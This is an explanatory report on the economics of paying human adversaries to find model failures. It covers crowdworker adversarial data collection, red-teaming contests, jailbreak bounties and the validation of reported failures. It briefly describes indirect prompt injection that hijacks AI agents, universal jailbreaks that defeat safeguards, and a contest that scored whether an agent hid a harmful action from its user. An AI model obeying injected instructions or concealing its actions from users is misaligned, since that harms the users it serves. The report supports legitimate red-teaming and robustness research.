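# Cost, incentives and productivity of human adversaries in data collection

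## What human adversaries are paid to produce

In AI development, a human adversary is a person who earns money or a prize by finding inputs on which a model fails. The model may be a program that answers questions about a text, a filter that flags hate speech, or a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers and researchers pay for these failures because they can train the next version of the model on them and use the effort each one took to find to measure how robust the current version is. An adversary who looks for harmful output is usually called a red-teamer, a term AI developers took from cybersecurity.

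*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods for attacking generative AI systems. People did the attacking in 38 of them. The other 190 used an automated attacker, a program (usually a language model) that searches for failures without a person writing each input. These figures count publications, so they do not show how money or hours were divided. Participants ranged from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to licensed professionals, and they had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Some organisers paid a fixed sum, some offered prizes, and others appealed to people's wish to make AI safer.

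### One turn of the loop

Reading comprehension provides a harmless example. A model receives a passage and a question, and must answer with words from the passage. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write questions that such a model would get wrong. One passage is about varmint hunting, the American term for killing wild animals regarded as pests. It lists rodents, coyotes, crows, foxes, feral cats and feral hogs as common varmints, and adds that some former varmints, such as wolves, are now protected. It ends with the nutria, a non-native rodent so destructive that Louisiana set up a bounty programme to control it.

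Suppose a worker reads this passage, types "Which rodent does Louisiana have a bounty on?" and highlights "nutria" as the correct answer. The passage and question go to the target model, which the worker is trying to make answer incorrectly. The model answers "nutria", so the worker's attempt fails.

Software makes that judgement by comparing the words in the two answers. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that also occur in the worker's answer, recall (R) is the share of the worker's words that also occur in the model's answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Bartolo and colleagues counted any F1 above 40% as a win for the model. They chose a low threshold so that trivial differences in wording would not be treated as errors. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model returns "New York City", for example, P is 2/3, R is 1, and F1 is 80%.

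The worker sees on-screen advice to avoid words that appear in the paragraph, and so next asks "Which former pest may hunters no longer shoot?", with "wolves" as the correct answer. This time the model answers "coyotes". The two answers have no overlap, so the worker has produced a fooling example, an input on which the target model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Each task paid $2.00 and asked for up to five fooling examples.

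An example that fools the model may still be useless. Suppose the worker had asked "Which animal do people hunt as a varmint?" and highlighted "crows", and the model had returned "foxes". The software would record a failure, although the passage supports both answers. Someone other than the writer therefore has to check the example, a step called validation. A fooling example that passes this check is a validated fooling example. Bartolo and colleagues asked three more people to answer each test question and kept it if at least one of them matched the writer. That rule is lenient, since one checker in three might well pick "crows" by chance. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) were stricter in *Adversarial NLI*. They required two checkers to agree with the writer, brought in a third if the first two split, and discarded the example if the writer and the checkers still disagreed.

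The remaining examples go into a training set or a test set, and then the loop can start again against a better model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran this loop for twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). In each round, workers wrote 550 examples, other workers labelled them without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers trained the model further on everything collected so far. A round took about a day, and the next day's workers faced the updated model.

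### Training data and a reading of robustness

Researchers call the repeated version of this loop dynamic adversarial data collection. The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) lists two benefits: it measures how good current methods are, and it produces data for training stronger models.

Nie and colleagues showed the value of adversarial examples as training data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa, a language model, answered 19.3% of the second round's test questions correctly after training on standard data and the first round of adversarial examples. Guessing would give 33%, but the test set consists of questions that had fooled models of the same kind. After training on the second round's examples as well, the model reached 44.3%, and its score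 on an ordinary test of the same skill stayed at about 93%. Such gains require many examples. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary examples, written without reference to a model, produced the more accurate model for the first four rounds. By the twentieth round, models trained on adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts.

Human adversaries also produce a measure of how easily people can fool a model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) used the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors confirmed by other people divided by the total number of examples the writers produced. *Models in the Loop* (2021) used time per validated fooling example, which includes time spent on failed tries, as a single figure for comparing data collection methods. Even without validation, the success rate falls as the target model gets stronger.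 In *Beat the AI*, workers fooled the weakest of three models 59.4% of the time, the middle one 47.1% and the strongest 44.0%.

Such a number depends on who the writers were and what passages they worked with. Nie and colleagues caution that a lower error rate in their own results indicates a better model only if the writers' skill and the passages' difficulty stay the same. In a keynote at the 2022 workshop, Sam Bowman of New York University accepted that adversarial collection is useful for training, finding the conditions under which models fail, and live head-to-head comparisons. But he argued that it cannot produce a fixed benchmark for future models, because it distorts the mix of questions and can change the ranking to the disadvantage of systems that resemble the current best. The wolves question, for example, would be in the test set only because one model had missed it. A later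 model with different weaknesses might answer it easily and fail on questions that nobody thought to write.

The two products also require different records. A team that only wants training data can throw away every question the model got right, but those questions are needed to measure how hard the model is to break, because the 59.4% above can't be calculated without them.

### Hired workers, prize competitions and bounties

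Sponsors find adversaries in three ways, the oldest of which is to hire them. The sponsor chooses the people, sets the task and pays for the work, often with a bonus for each confirmed success, as Nie and colleagues did. Hired adversaries don't have to be anonymous crowdworkers. For the hate-speech part of Dynabench, an online platform for running the loop on several language tasks, the organisers judged the subject too complex for a crowd, so they employed analysts and gave them training and feedback throughout.

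A prize competition is an open contest with an end date, in which winners share prizes announced in advance. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs the best-known series on its Arena website. Its contest of March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for breaking a target first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored it together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The sponsor of a competition knows in advance how much it will pay, but not how much work participants will do. A later Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, had a $40,000 pool and drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 distinct attempts and succeeded 8,648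 times.

A bounty, by contrast, is a standing offer to pay for each qualifying model failure, so the sponsor knows what each one will cost but not how many there will be. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers a reward for universal jailbreaks, single reusable methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions, here about biological risks. In July 2026 OpenAI made it a continuing private programme and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI may make smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. People who try and fail may get nothing, and the sponsor is not billed for their hours.

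In practice the three overlap. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan invites top performers from its public contests to join paid testing work. A contest can therefore also serve as a hiring test. The article also reports that the company runs private contests for AI developers, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

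### From reading passages to AI agents

This line of research began around 2017, and Nie and colleagues traced their method to two projects from that year. One made a game of training software agents over several rounds, and the other set "builders" of language systems against "breakers" who tried to make those systems fail. By 2019 other researchers had used the idea to make classifiers of offensive dialogue harder to fool. *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI* followed, and by 2021 Dynabench hosted four tasks with about 268,000 examples in total. All of this work targeted models that labelled or extracted text, and a failure was a wrong answer.

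Because a chatbot writes free text, a failure now means output that the developer has forbidden, and the sponsor has to tell the adversary what that is. Some sponsors never did so precisely. Feffer and colleagues found instructions ranging from a loose request to make the AI behave badly, in a 2022 exercise at Anthropic, to lists of harm categories with criteria for each. Where a developer surrounds a model with filters and other safeguards, the adversary has to defeat those too, and "target model" then means the model together with its safeguards.

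Since 2025 much of the attention has moved to agents, systems that read e-mail, browse the web or edit code on a user's behalf. Attackers may be able to hijack an agent just by hiding instructions in a web page or message that it reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a contest on indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes, its largest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it.

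These contests keep the steps of the loop. In the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants saw the agent's response, revised their attack as often as they liked, and asked for a verdict only when they thought it had worked, which they did in about one attempt in four. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored whether the agent's final message to the user hid the fact.

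### Why the next failure costs more

When a sponsor trains a model on the failures, the model improves and fails less often, so the next adversary needs more tries to find a failure. The three rounds that Nie and colleagues ran show this pattern. The figures below cover only passages from Wikipedia, the one source of text that all three rounds shared.

| Round | Target model | Validated model error rate | Mean tries per passage | Mean seconds per validated fooling example |
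|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, with round 1 data | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa, with data from rounds 1 and 2 | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 |

The error rate is the most reliable column. The researchers stopped writers after five tries in round 1 and after ten in later rounds, so the higher limit accounts for some of the jump in tries. The time per example fell slightly between rounds 2 and 3. The researchers also raised the pay as the rounds got harder, which increases the cost of an example even where the time did not rise.

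Workers' success rate might fall because they tire or use up their best ideas, rather than because the model improves. Wallace and colleagues tested this by having a second group of workers attack a model that was never updated for the same twenty rounds. That group's success rate stayed roughly level, while it fell for the group whose target improved each round. Dziemian and colleagues saw something similar on a much larger scale: successes against each of their thirteen target models rose in step with attempts throughout the contest. Over the periods these teams observed, then, finding a failure in an unchanged model took a steady number of attempts, and it took more when the model was fixed between rounds.

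In that contest, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and about 200 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5% did. The organisers hid the models' names, so reputation is unlikely to explain the gap, though participants could move freely between targets and did not spread their effort evenly.

Kiela and colleagues estimated that an adversarial inference example cost about $1.00 on average to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an ordinary one, and they expected the cost to rise with each round. They called the extra expense a research bet that each adversarial example is worth more. A sponsor wants failures to be cheap to find when it is collecting training data but expensive to find when it is testing a finished product, and the same company often does both.

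The supply of capable attackers also matters. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, attackers broke the weakest chatbots within minutes and the best-defended ones usually within about a day. The top performer on that original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Developers have since made their models substantially more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than manipulating a chatbot, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Fredrikson said that the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep it, though he has a commercial interest in describing the work as difficult.

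## The cost of one validated fooling example

A sponsor wants validated fooling examples but pays human adversaries for attempts, most of which fail. The cost of one validated example therefore depends on the cost of an attempt and the number of attempts needed to produce a model error that checkers confirm.

### Building the formula

Suppose a worker earns w dollars an hour and spends an average of t hours on each attempt, meaning any input the worker tries on the target model, successful or not. An average attempt costs w × t dollars in wages. Checking adds an average of k dollars per attempt, and k is smaller if the sponsor checks only the apparent successes.

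Let v be the validated model error rate, counted per attempt. A thousand attempts cost 1,000 × (w × t + k) and produce 1,000 × v validated fooling examples, so each example costs (w × t + k) ÷ v.

The sponsor may also pay a success bonus, b, once for each validated example. And it has set-up costs, S, such as writing instructions, building an interface and screening workers, which it can spread over all N validated examples that the project produces. Altogether:

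Cost per validated fooling example = (w × t + k) ÷ v + b + S ÷ N

In an example with invented prices, workers earn $15 an hour and each attempt takes one minute, so an attempt costs 25 cents in wages plus 15 cents for checking. The sponsor also pays a 50-cent bonus per success and spends $1,000 on set-up to get 1,000 examples, or $1 each. If 17.6% of attempts succeed, the attempts behind one success cost $0.40 ÷ 0.176 = $2.27, and the total is $3.77. If 8.8% succeed, the attempts cost $4.55 and the total is $6.05. Halving the success rate doubles the cost of attempts, but the total rises by only 60% because the bonus and set-up cost don't change.

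The two error rates in this example come from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). Crowdworkers fooled the best model trained only on human-written questions 17.6% of the time, and 8.8% of the time after the researchers added machine-written adversarial questions to the training data.

As the error rate falls, attempts eventually account for most of the cost. With the same invented prices, a drop from 18% to 17% adds 13 cents to the cost of an example, while a drop from 2% to 1% adds $20. At 1%, the bonus and set-up together make up less than 4% of the total. A sponsor with a strong target model therefore needs good estimates of the wage, the time per attempt and the error rate, but only rough estimates of the rest.

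The calculation above assumes a fixed time per attempt, but that time may change as the target gets harder to fool. Between the first two rounds that Nie and colleagues ran, the validated error rate on Wikipedia passages more than halved. With a fixed time per attempt, this would have raised the time per validated fooling example from 199 seconds to about 450, but it rose only to 355. Multiplying time per success by the error rate gives roughly 36 seconds per attempt in round 1, 29 in round 2 and 23 in round 3. If both figures count attempts in the same way, writers worked faster as the targets improved, perhaps through practice or because they gave less thought to each try.

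### Unassisted baselines from one controlled study

In the formula, the writing time per validated fooling example is t ÷ v, which excludes the checkers' time. A sponsor can multiply it by any wage to get the writing cost.

*Models in the Loop* provides two unusually comparable baselines, because the researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to collection methods and drew every passage from the same pool. In both the ordinary and adversarial conditions, workers wrote five questions about a Wikipedia passage and highlighted the answers for the same base pay. Workers in the adversarial condition also saw answers from the target, the best question-answering model on Dynabench at the time, and earned a bonus for each validated question that fooled it. They could submit questions that the target had answered correctly, unlike workers in *Beat the AI*.

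Ordinary collection took a median of 57.2 seconds per question, and 0.63% of the questions were valid and fooled the model. The researchers put the time per validated fooling example at 11,537 seconds, or about 3 hours 12 minutes. Adversarial collection took 61.5 seconds per question, 1.86% of the questions were valid and fooled the model, and each validated fooling example took 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes. Workers trying to fool the model spent about four seconds longer on each question and succeeded about three times as often.

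Each condition produced 2,000 validated questions, so a rate of 0.63% means that only about 13 fooled the model. Chance could easily change that count by a quarter, so the figure of 11,537 seconds is only approximate. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap between 13 and the roughly 37 in the adversarial condition.

### Why the published times are higher than the simple quotient

Dividing the time per question by the error rate gives less than the published time per validated fooling example. For ordinary collection, 57.2 seconds ÷ 0.0063 gives 9,079 seconds, while the published figure is 11,537. For adversarial collection, 61.5 seconds ÷ 0.0186 gives 3,306 seconds, while the published figure is 4,863.

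The researchers call their measure the median time per validated fooling example and give no formula for it. They most likely divided the total working time by the number of successes, which amounts to using the mean time per question, whereas 57.2 and 61.5 are medians. The two differ when a few questions take very long. If four questions take 50 seconds each and a fifth takes 150, the median is 50 but the mean is 70. Working backwards from the published results gives a mean of about 73 seconds per question for ordinary collection and about 90 for adversarial.

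The rest of the study fits this explanation. The researchers tested twenty conditions, most of which gave workers software help, and in all twenty the published time is between 24% and 47% higher than the median time divided by the error rate. A few slow questions in each condition would produce a gap in this direction. This is an inference, since the researchers do not describe how they calculated the published time.

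The adversarial figure of 4,863 seconds may also be out of date. It appeared in the first version of *Models in the Loop*, from December 2021, which used half as many examples per condition and gave an error rate of 1.62%. The final version gives an error rate of 1.86% but the same time, although the thirteen other conditions in the same tables all have new times. If the mean time per question barely changed between the versions, the correct figure would be about 4,200 seconds. With either figure, a validated fooling example took well under half as long as in ordinary collection.

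The mean is the right figure for a budget because a sponsor also pays for the slow attempts. A sponsor who budgeted from the medians in this study would have run short by a fifth to a third.

At the hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, 4,863 seconds of writing costs about $20. The bonus, 50 cents in the first version of the study, adds little. Three other workers also judged every question. At a success rate of 1.86%, one success takes about 54 questions, so each validated fooling example required about 160 judgements. If each judgement took 20 seconds, checking would add about $13. A sponsor that wanted only fooling examples could avoid most of that expense by checking just the questions the model got wrong.

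The researchers checked everything because they trained on every valid question, including the large majority that the target had answered correctly. A model trained on this adversarial set had an average F1 score of 34.2 on a test made of questions that had fooled BERT, an earlier language model, compared with 28.3 for a model trained on the ordinary set. On twelve other reading-comprehension tests, it averaged 58.8 against 52.0. Only about one question in fifty had actually fooled the target, so much of the benefit may have come from questions that workers wrote to fool it but didn't. The 81 minutes per success is the useful figure for someone measuring robustness, but for a buyer of training data who keeps all of those questions, the relevant figure is closer to 61.5 seconds per question.

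### Questions about pictures

A success can take minutes when the target model is weaker. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers looked at a photograph and typed questions until a model answered one wrongly. The model had won a 2020 competition for answering questions about images. Each validated success took workers an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds. The medians were 4 tries and 167 seconds, so the mean time was about 35% higher than the median, a gap similar to the one in *Models in the Loop*. At $15 an hour, the mean writing time costs 94 cents per validated success.

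Workers in this study decided for themselves whether the model had made a mistake. They claimed success on 33,074 of 75,669 examples (43.71%), and checkers confirmed 28,522 (37.69% of all examples). Wrong claims are the reason to pay bonuses only after validation. Paying a bonus for every claim would have raised the bonus cost per validated example by 16%.

Checking each validated example also took at least twelve contributions from people other than its writer. Two people judged each claimed success, and a third decided if they disagreed. Ten more people then answered each surviving question to give the researchers a reliable set of correct answers. At 20 seconds apiece, the twelve contributions would have taken about as long as finding the question.

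The study's two measures of success don't agree. An error rate of 37.69% implies one success in every 2.7 tries, but the average was 5.25. The total of 75,669 therefore can't include every question that workers typed. It probably counts only what they submitted at the end of a series of tries. Using 37.69% in the formula with the time for a single try would give about half the real cost. The error rate and the time per attempt have to refer to the same unit, whether a typed question, a finished submission or a whole passage.

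The limit on tries can cause a similar mismatch in the other direction. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, an error rate of 18.3% implies 5.5 examples per validated success, yet writers averaged 3.4 tries per passage. Nie and colleagues counted tries until the model made an error or the writer ran out of attempts, so a passage on which a writer gave up after five tries adds five tries to the count but no success.

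### Published prices in dollars

Few researchers have published what they paid for each example. Kiela and colleagues learned through personal communication with the datasets' creators that an inference example cost $0.50 in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI, while an adversarial one cost about $1.00. SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018) are large collections that crowdworkers wrote without a model to beat. Other workers checked 20,000 examples in SNLI and 40,000 in MultiNLI, which at those prices cost about $10,000 and $25,600 respectively.

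The adversarial price of $1 is plausible but low. If it covers one validated fooling example, a writer working at the pace of the second and third rounds (355 and 337 seconds per success) would earn a little over $10 an hour, with nothing left to pay the checkers. Kiela and colleagues don't say which examples the average covers or whether it includes set-up.

They defended the higher price by arguing that an adversarial test may stay difficult for longer, so the extra expense "could turn out to be a bargain". A test that costs twice as much per example has to remain useful for about twice as long for the sponsor to break even. They had no data on how long such tests last.

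### A worked case from 2026

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) contains enough detail to fill in most of the formula for current AI agents. It tests a defence that converts outside text into a picture before the model reads it, on the theory that models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. Seven experienced red-teamers, recruited through a specialist company, spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, trying to make an agent with access to a simulated bank account do what an attacker wanted. They worked on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. They could attack with the defence on or off, and they saw the agent's reply and each action it took, so they could adjust the next attempt.

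The $20,000 works out at about $139 an hour, including whatever the company kept. The red-teamers submitted 2,894 attacks, or one every three minutes, at about $6.91 each. Of these, 386 (13.3%) succeeded, so each success cost about $52 and took about 22 minutes on average.

The other terms in the formula are small or unknown. Zhang and colleagues paid the red-teamers for their time and mention no success bonus. Checking cost almost nothing because a program did it. The $20,000 probably excludes the cost of running the models and of the researchers' own work on the interface where the red-teamers typed their attacks, since the paper lists neither. The $52 is therefore best read as a minimum.

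The definition of success affects the price even more. A program from AgentDojo, a published set of simulated tasks for testing agents, scored each attack. It recorded a success only if the agent completed the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to the wrong account did not count. Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser rule on a set of fixed attacks that counted any attempted harmful action, even if the agent got the details wrong. This raised the share of successful attacks by at most 6.2 percentage points.

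The count was generous in another respect. An attack was among the 386 if it worked against at least one model, with the defence on or off, so it could fail against the stronger models and still count. The attacks covered 42 pairs of a legitimate task and a harmful goal. With the defence off, they succeeded on 41 pairs against Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 against GPT-5.4 mini, 8 against GPT-5.5 and 6 against Claude Opus 4.7. A failure in the strongest model must have cost far more than $52, but Zhang and colleagues do not break down the hours by model, so nobody can calculate how much more.

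Under its default instructions, the target, Claude Haiku 4.5, often held back from making payments when the request was unclear, and no attack succeeded in the trials that Zhang and colleagues report. For the experiments, they told it to act without asking for clarification. With the default instructions, the same 144 hours might have produced far fewer successes, each at a much higher cost.

Many of the 386 successes were different ways of causing the same failure. If each task pair is counted once per model and defence setting (off or on), the attacks caused 99 distinct failures out of a possible 336, at about $202 each. The $52 figure is more useful to a sponsor who wants many varied attacks to train on, and the $202 figure to one who wants to know what it cost to find each distinct failure.

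Human checking would add to the cost. A simulated bank can check a transfer automatically, but if the failure were a piece of forbidden text, an expert might have to read it. If a reviewer at the same $139 an hour spent ten minutes on each of the 386 successes, that would add $23 per success, for a total of $75. If the reviewer then rejected one in ten, each validated fooling example would cost $83.

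### Why the figures can't be ranked

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Human adversaries and target | What counted as a success | Share that succeeded | Mean time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models in the Loop*, ordinary | Crowdworkers, question-answering model | Model wrong, and other workers confirmed the question | 0.63% | 11,537 s |
| *Models in the Loop*, adversarial | Crowdworkers, question-answering model | Same | 1.86% | 4,863 s (perhaps 4,200) |
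| Sheng and colleagues | Crowdworkers, image-question model | Writer's claim, which other workers confirmed | 37.69% | 226 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven experts, four AI agents | Program found the exact goal met on at least one model | 13.3% | 1,343 s |

The figures in the last column were collected under different conditions, so they do not show that a 2026 agent is easier to break than a 2021 question-answering model. The people in the last row were specialists who cost about $139 an hour, could choose among four models, and needed to succeed against only one. The question-answering model faced crowdworkers who could submit any valid question, whether or not it fooled the model.

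Error rates with the same name can measure different things. Kiela and colleagues reported a validated error rate of 33.24% for natural language inference over four rounds. Nie and colleagues had run the first three of those rounds, with an overall rate below 10%, and the fourth had only just begun. New data is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the two teams probably divided by different totals. Kiela and colleagues also warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable between tasks, because the interfaces and target models differ.

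Sheng and colleagues compared their 37.69% success rate with an overall 9.52% for *Adversarial NLI* and suggested that models are much easier to fool with questions about images than with inference problems. They may well be right about the direction, but their own average of 5.25 tries per success implies a rate of about 19%, which would reduce the gap from four times to two. The figures also come from different models and writers.

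Fooling rates can differ just as much between two studies of the same task. Crowdworkers fooled the target in *Models in the Loop* 1.86% of the time, whereas the earlier study that trained on machine-written questions reported 8.8% for its best model. *Models in the Loop* suggests that its rate was lower because its target was more robust and its checking stricter. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), a small group of researchers wrote their own questions and fooled a model in roughly half of their attempts, excluding cases in which the software had misjudged the answer.

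Prices and target models have also changed. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are about a decade old and reflect the pay rates of that time, and the target models of 2019 to 2021 output a label or selected a few words from a passage. Every figure here from before 2025 is best treated as historical. The older studies still show how the parts of the formula vary with one another. They are also useful for comparisons within a single experiment, such as the one between ordinary and adversarial collection, where the workers, passages and checks were alike.

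A sponsor can measure its own error rate and time per attempt in a pilot. If attempts are roughly independent and the pilot ends with 25 validated successes, the estimated error rate will be within about 20% of the true rate about two times in three. At the prices in *Render Before Reading*, 25 successes would take a little over nine hours of expert time and cost about $1,300. At an error rate of 1.86%, they would take about 1,300 questions from crowdworkers. A pilot with only two or three adversaries is less reliable than its number of successes suggests, because one unusually good person can account for most of them.

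## Checking that a reported failure is real

If an adversary attaches a wrong reference answer (the answer the model is supposed to give) to a question, a good model will answer correctly and the software will record a failure. Collecting the examples that a model gets "wrong" therefore also collects the adversaries' mistakes. Against a strong model, those mistakes can outnumber the real failures even if the adversaries are careful.

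Suppose adversaries submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong reference answer. The model answers 2% of the other 950 incorrectly, which gives 19 real failures. If it answers 98% of the 50 correctly, 49 correct answers are marked as failures. The software then counts 68 failures, of which only 19 (28%) are real.

More generally, let e be the share of submissions with a wrong reference answer, and m the rate at which the model truly fails:

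Genuine share of reported failures = (1 − e) × m ÷ [(1 − e) × m + e × (1 − m)]

If writers misjudge 5% of the model's answers, the share of reported failures that are real is 93% for a model that fails 40% of the time, 28% for one that fails 2% of the time, and 9% for one that fails 0.5% of the time. The same writers can therefore produce fairly clean data against a weak model and mostly false reports against a strong one. Sheng and colleagues used a weak model that answered questions about images, and checkers rejected only 14% of the successes that writers claimed.

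Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for a strong model in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists reviewed questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Of these, 98 came from the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on dozens of subjects. In 86 of the 98, the question or the reference answer was defective, in 4 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in only 8 was the model wrong. Across the four benchmarks they audited this way, 12 of 250 apparent failures (5%) were real. Three of the four benchmarks consist largely of exercises and exam questions that nobody wrote to defeat a model, but selecting one model's failures has the same effect whoever wrote the questions.

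### Several checkers

The table shows what happens to the 68 reported failures if each checker is right 90% of the time and the checkers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule for keeping a reported failure | Real failures kept (of 19) | Faulty questions kept (of 49) | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| One checker approves | 17.1 | 4.9 | 78% |
| At least one of three approves | 19.0 | 13.3 | 59% |
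| At least two of three approve | 18.5 | 1.4 | 93% |
| All three approve | 13.9 | 0.05 | Over 99% |

A majority of three checkers is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so it keeps 97.2% of the real failures and 2.8% of the faulty questions. Requiring all three to approve removes almost every faulty question but loses about five of the 19 real failures. *Beat the AI* required only one match in three, which does worse than a single checker on this measure.

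Having three checkers judge each of 68 questions takes 204 judgements. Nie and colleagues called in a third checker only when the first two disagreed, which gives the same verdicts as a majority of three. If each checker is right 90% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of questions, so this method needs about 148 judgements, or eight for each real failure it keeps.

When real failures are very rare, a substantial share of the failures confirmed by even a majority vote can be false. If the model truly fails on only 0.5% of questions, 77% of the failures confirmed by the vote are real.

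### When checkers share the writer's error

The calculation depends on checkers making different mistakes. But checkers often come from the same pool as the writers, follow the same instructions and read the same misleading sentence. Suppose every checker makes the same mistake as the writer on a fifth of the 49 faulty questions. About ten faulty questions then always pass. The genuine share after a majority vote falls from 93% to 63%, and no number of checkers could raise it above 66%. The sponsor then gains more from checkers with more expertise or time than from extra checkers of the same kind.

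Humanity's Last Exam shows how a hurried review can let errors through. FutureHouse audited 321 of its chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50%, and left the rest open to interpretation. He attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions, because the organisers designed the exam so that leading models would fail it. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

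### Checking procedures in use

*Models in the Loop* had three people check each question, all recruited separately from the writers and trained beforehand. The researchers also inspected a sample by hand and discarded the work of any writer whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time.

The reported Fleiss' kappa among the checkers is 0.46. Kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa falls when nearly all the items belong to one category, so a value of 0.46 does not necessarily mean the checkers were inaccurate. Independent checkers who were each right 90% of the time would produce it if about 86% of the questions were valid. Less accurate checkers who made the same mistakes could also produce it, because kappa measures agreement rather than correctness.

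Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a filter to block any sentence in which a story's character is injured, then hired contractors to write injuries that it would miss (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). For each successful attempt that Redwood used to test the filter, two other contractors judged whether the text described an injury, and a third person settled disagreements. Checkers first had to label ten examples correctly, and they did not know where a text had come from.

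The two checkers disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary story excerpts and on 10.2% of adversarial ones. If their errors were independent, each checker was right about 99.8% of the time on ordinary text and about 95% on adversarial text. Part of the gap is because few ordinary excerpts contained anything resembling an injury. A sponsor should test checkers on adversarial examples, since a high score on ordinary text doesn't show how well they will judge adversarial text.

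Redwood saved money by labelling 89% of its training excerpts only once, and spent the savings on its tests. It labelled 100,033 ordinary test excerpts twice and found two or three failures for each version of the filter. Checking random samples is an expensive way to find rare failures, so it makes sense to hire adversaries to look for them.

Sheng and colleagues also asked their checkers whether the image was necessary and sufficient to answer the writer's question. "What is the capital of USA?" fails this test because people can answer it without the image. The researchers mixed in questions with known answers to identify careless workers.

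### Errors in the automatic comparison

Software that compares a model's answer with the reference answer sometimes misjudges it. Three annotators who took part in a 2022 question-writing contest reviewed their 100 questions for *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* and found that the software had misjudged the model's answers to 12 of them. For one, they had asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model named the film itself. The two answers shared enough words for the software to count the model as correct.

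Ten of the 12 errors were real failures that the software had missed, and the other two were false successes that arose when the annotators highlighted the wrong answer. The software therefore missed 10 of 55 real failures, or 18%. A sponsor who checks only the reported successes will never find these missed failures, so the measured error rate will be too low unless someone also checks a sample of the attempts recorded as unsuccessful.

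In physics the comparison tends to err the other way. Ansari and colleagues found that on one benchmark, PHYBench, 40 of 56 apparent failures were correct answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. For instance, the grader gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

### Failures that are real but minor

A failure can pass every check and still be of little use. Ziegler and colleagues report that their contractors tended to submit borderline or ambiguous injuries, especially against the versions of the filter with the most adversarial training. Redwood's rule counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, so a bruise counted as much as a death. Once the filter caught obvious injuries, the easiest way to succeed was to imply an injury without describing it directly.

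To measure this drift, one researcher rated ten successes against each of four versions of the filter, on a scale from 1 (no injury) to 10 (the most severe injury), without knowing which version each had fooled. The average was somewhat lower for the filters with more training. The most severe example against the original filter revealed that a character had only one hand left. The most severe against the final filter was a scene in the afterlife which implied that the character's father had died earlier. One person's ratings of forty texts are weak evidence, but the method takes little work and any sponsor could repeat it with more raters.

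Severe failures remained even though the contractors' successes were milder. Redwood's own researchers, using the same software, constructed examples with more direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. A drop in severity may mean that the model has improved or that the adversaries have settled into a habit. A sponsor can tell which by giving the same model to different people.

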